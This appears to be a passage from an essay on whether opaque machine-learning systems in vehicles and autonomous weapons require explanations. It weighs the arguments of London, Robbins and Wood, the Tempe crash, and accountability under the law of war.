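Some philosophers argue that rules should not require explanation where people can show that a system is reliable. Alex John London makes the best-known version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Applied to machines in general, it runs as follows:

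1. Doctors are right to prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands.
2. Trials showing that the benefits outweigh the harms justify this, even without an explanation.
3. Learned systems can go through comparable trials.
4. Therefore, where trials show that a learned system is reliable enough, people can be justified in using it without an explanation.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London adds that medicine has adopted harmful treatments because a plausible theory supported them. An explanation can make people too confident in something they should have tested.

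The third step is the weakest for military robots, because combat does not resemble peacetime tests the way future patients resemble those in a drug trial. London's argument is therefore a good reason to allow some opaque controllers on roads, where Waymo's injury record comes close to meeting his condition, but it gives much less support to opaque weapons. An interpretable weapon would have no combat record either, so it can't be assumed safe.

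In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Scott Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could cause, regardless of who or what makes it. Requiring all AI to be explainable would therefore prevent many harmless uses. He also argues that an explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. If they do, he says, they could write ordinary software that uses those considerations and would not need machine learning.

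The first point is convincing, because a network that adjusts a robot's suspension doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that selects targets. The catch is less convincing, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. For example, an officer who learns that a network identified a lorry as military because it was parked under trees can reject that reason, even though nobody knows how to write rules that recognise every military lorry.

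### Wood's case against relying on explanations in war

Nathan Wood applies similar doubts to weapons in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so explainable AI isn't relevant to them. Most military systems that do contain AI use fairly simple kinds that are easy to explain. He argues that explanations of the remaining, opaque systems mainly help designers and people who diagnose faults, and are much less useful to the soldiers who use the systems. He thinks it matters more that soldiers learn to work well with the machine.

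Wood also warns that people may think an explainable system makes fewer mistakes than it does, and so supervise it less carefully. He thinks supporters of research on explainable AI overestimate what it can do for soldiers, though he does not oppose the research.

The Tempe crash fits much of this argument. The readable records helped investigators and engineers, but the operator needed an earlier warning and better supervision by her employer. Research on explanations also supports Wood's warning, since people given explanations often report more trust without performing better. But his claim that most military AI is simple may not stay true for long, because defence companies now build robots on large general models.

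One reply to Wood is that the needs of designers and investigators are reason enough to require interpretability. If a robot fires on friendly troops, its army has to decide whether to ground every robot of that type. Engineers who can find the fault may be able to repair it and show that the repair works. If they can't find it, the army must either ground the fleet or accept a risk that nobody can measure well.

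### Responsibility and the law of war

Another reply is that someone must be responsible when a weapon kills the wrong people. Critics of autonomous weapons worry that nobody can be blamed for what an opaque controller does, because neither its designers nor its commander could have foreseen it. But people can be responsible for using a machine they don't understand. If tests show that a robot often mistakes farm vehicles for tanks, a commander who knows this and sends it into farmland is responsible for the likely result, even if nobody can explain the mistakes.

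Interpretability matters more for judging the designers. In Tempe, investigators could identify the decision to discard an object's earlier positions and ask whether a careful company would have made it. With an end-to-end network, they could still examine the training data and tests, but they might not be able to connect the death to a particular design choice.

Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An overall accuracy figure may be too general for a commander to make these judgements, just as a good average safety record on the roads can hide a danger to road workers. Software that classifies 98% of vehicles correctly might still misclassify half of all ambulances, which would make it dangerous near a hospital.

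The commander could learn about this problem from a separate accuracy figure for ambulances, or look at the camera image before approving an attack. An explanation might also help, for instance by showing that the software had ignored the red cross on a vehicle's side. The law requires sound judgement about the attack, and an explanation is only one way to inform that judgement.

If a weapon selects and attacks targets without human approval, nobody can use an explanation to stop a particular strike. Commanders must rely on what they already know about the weapon's behavior and on limits to where and when it may attack. After a suspected unlawful strike, investigators would need records of what the weapon's sensors detected and what orders it had received. Readable records could also show whether the software misclassified an ambulance as a military vehicle, or classified it correctly but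 attacked because someone had entered the wrong rule.
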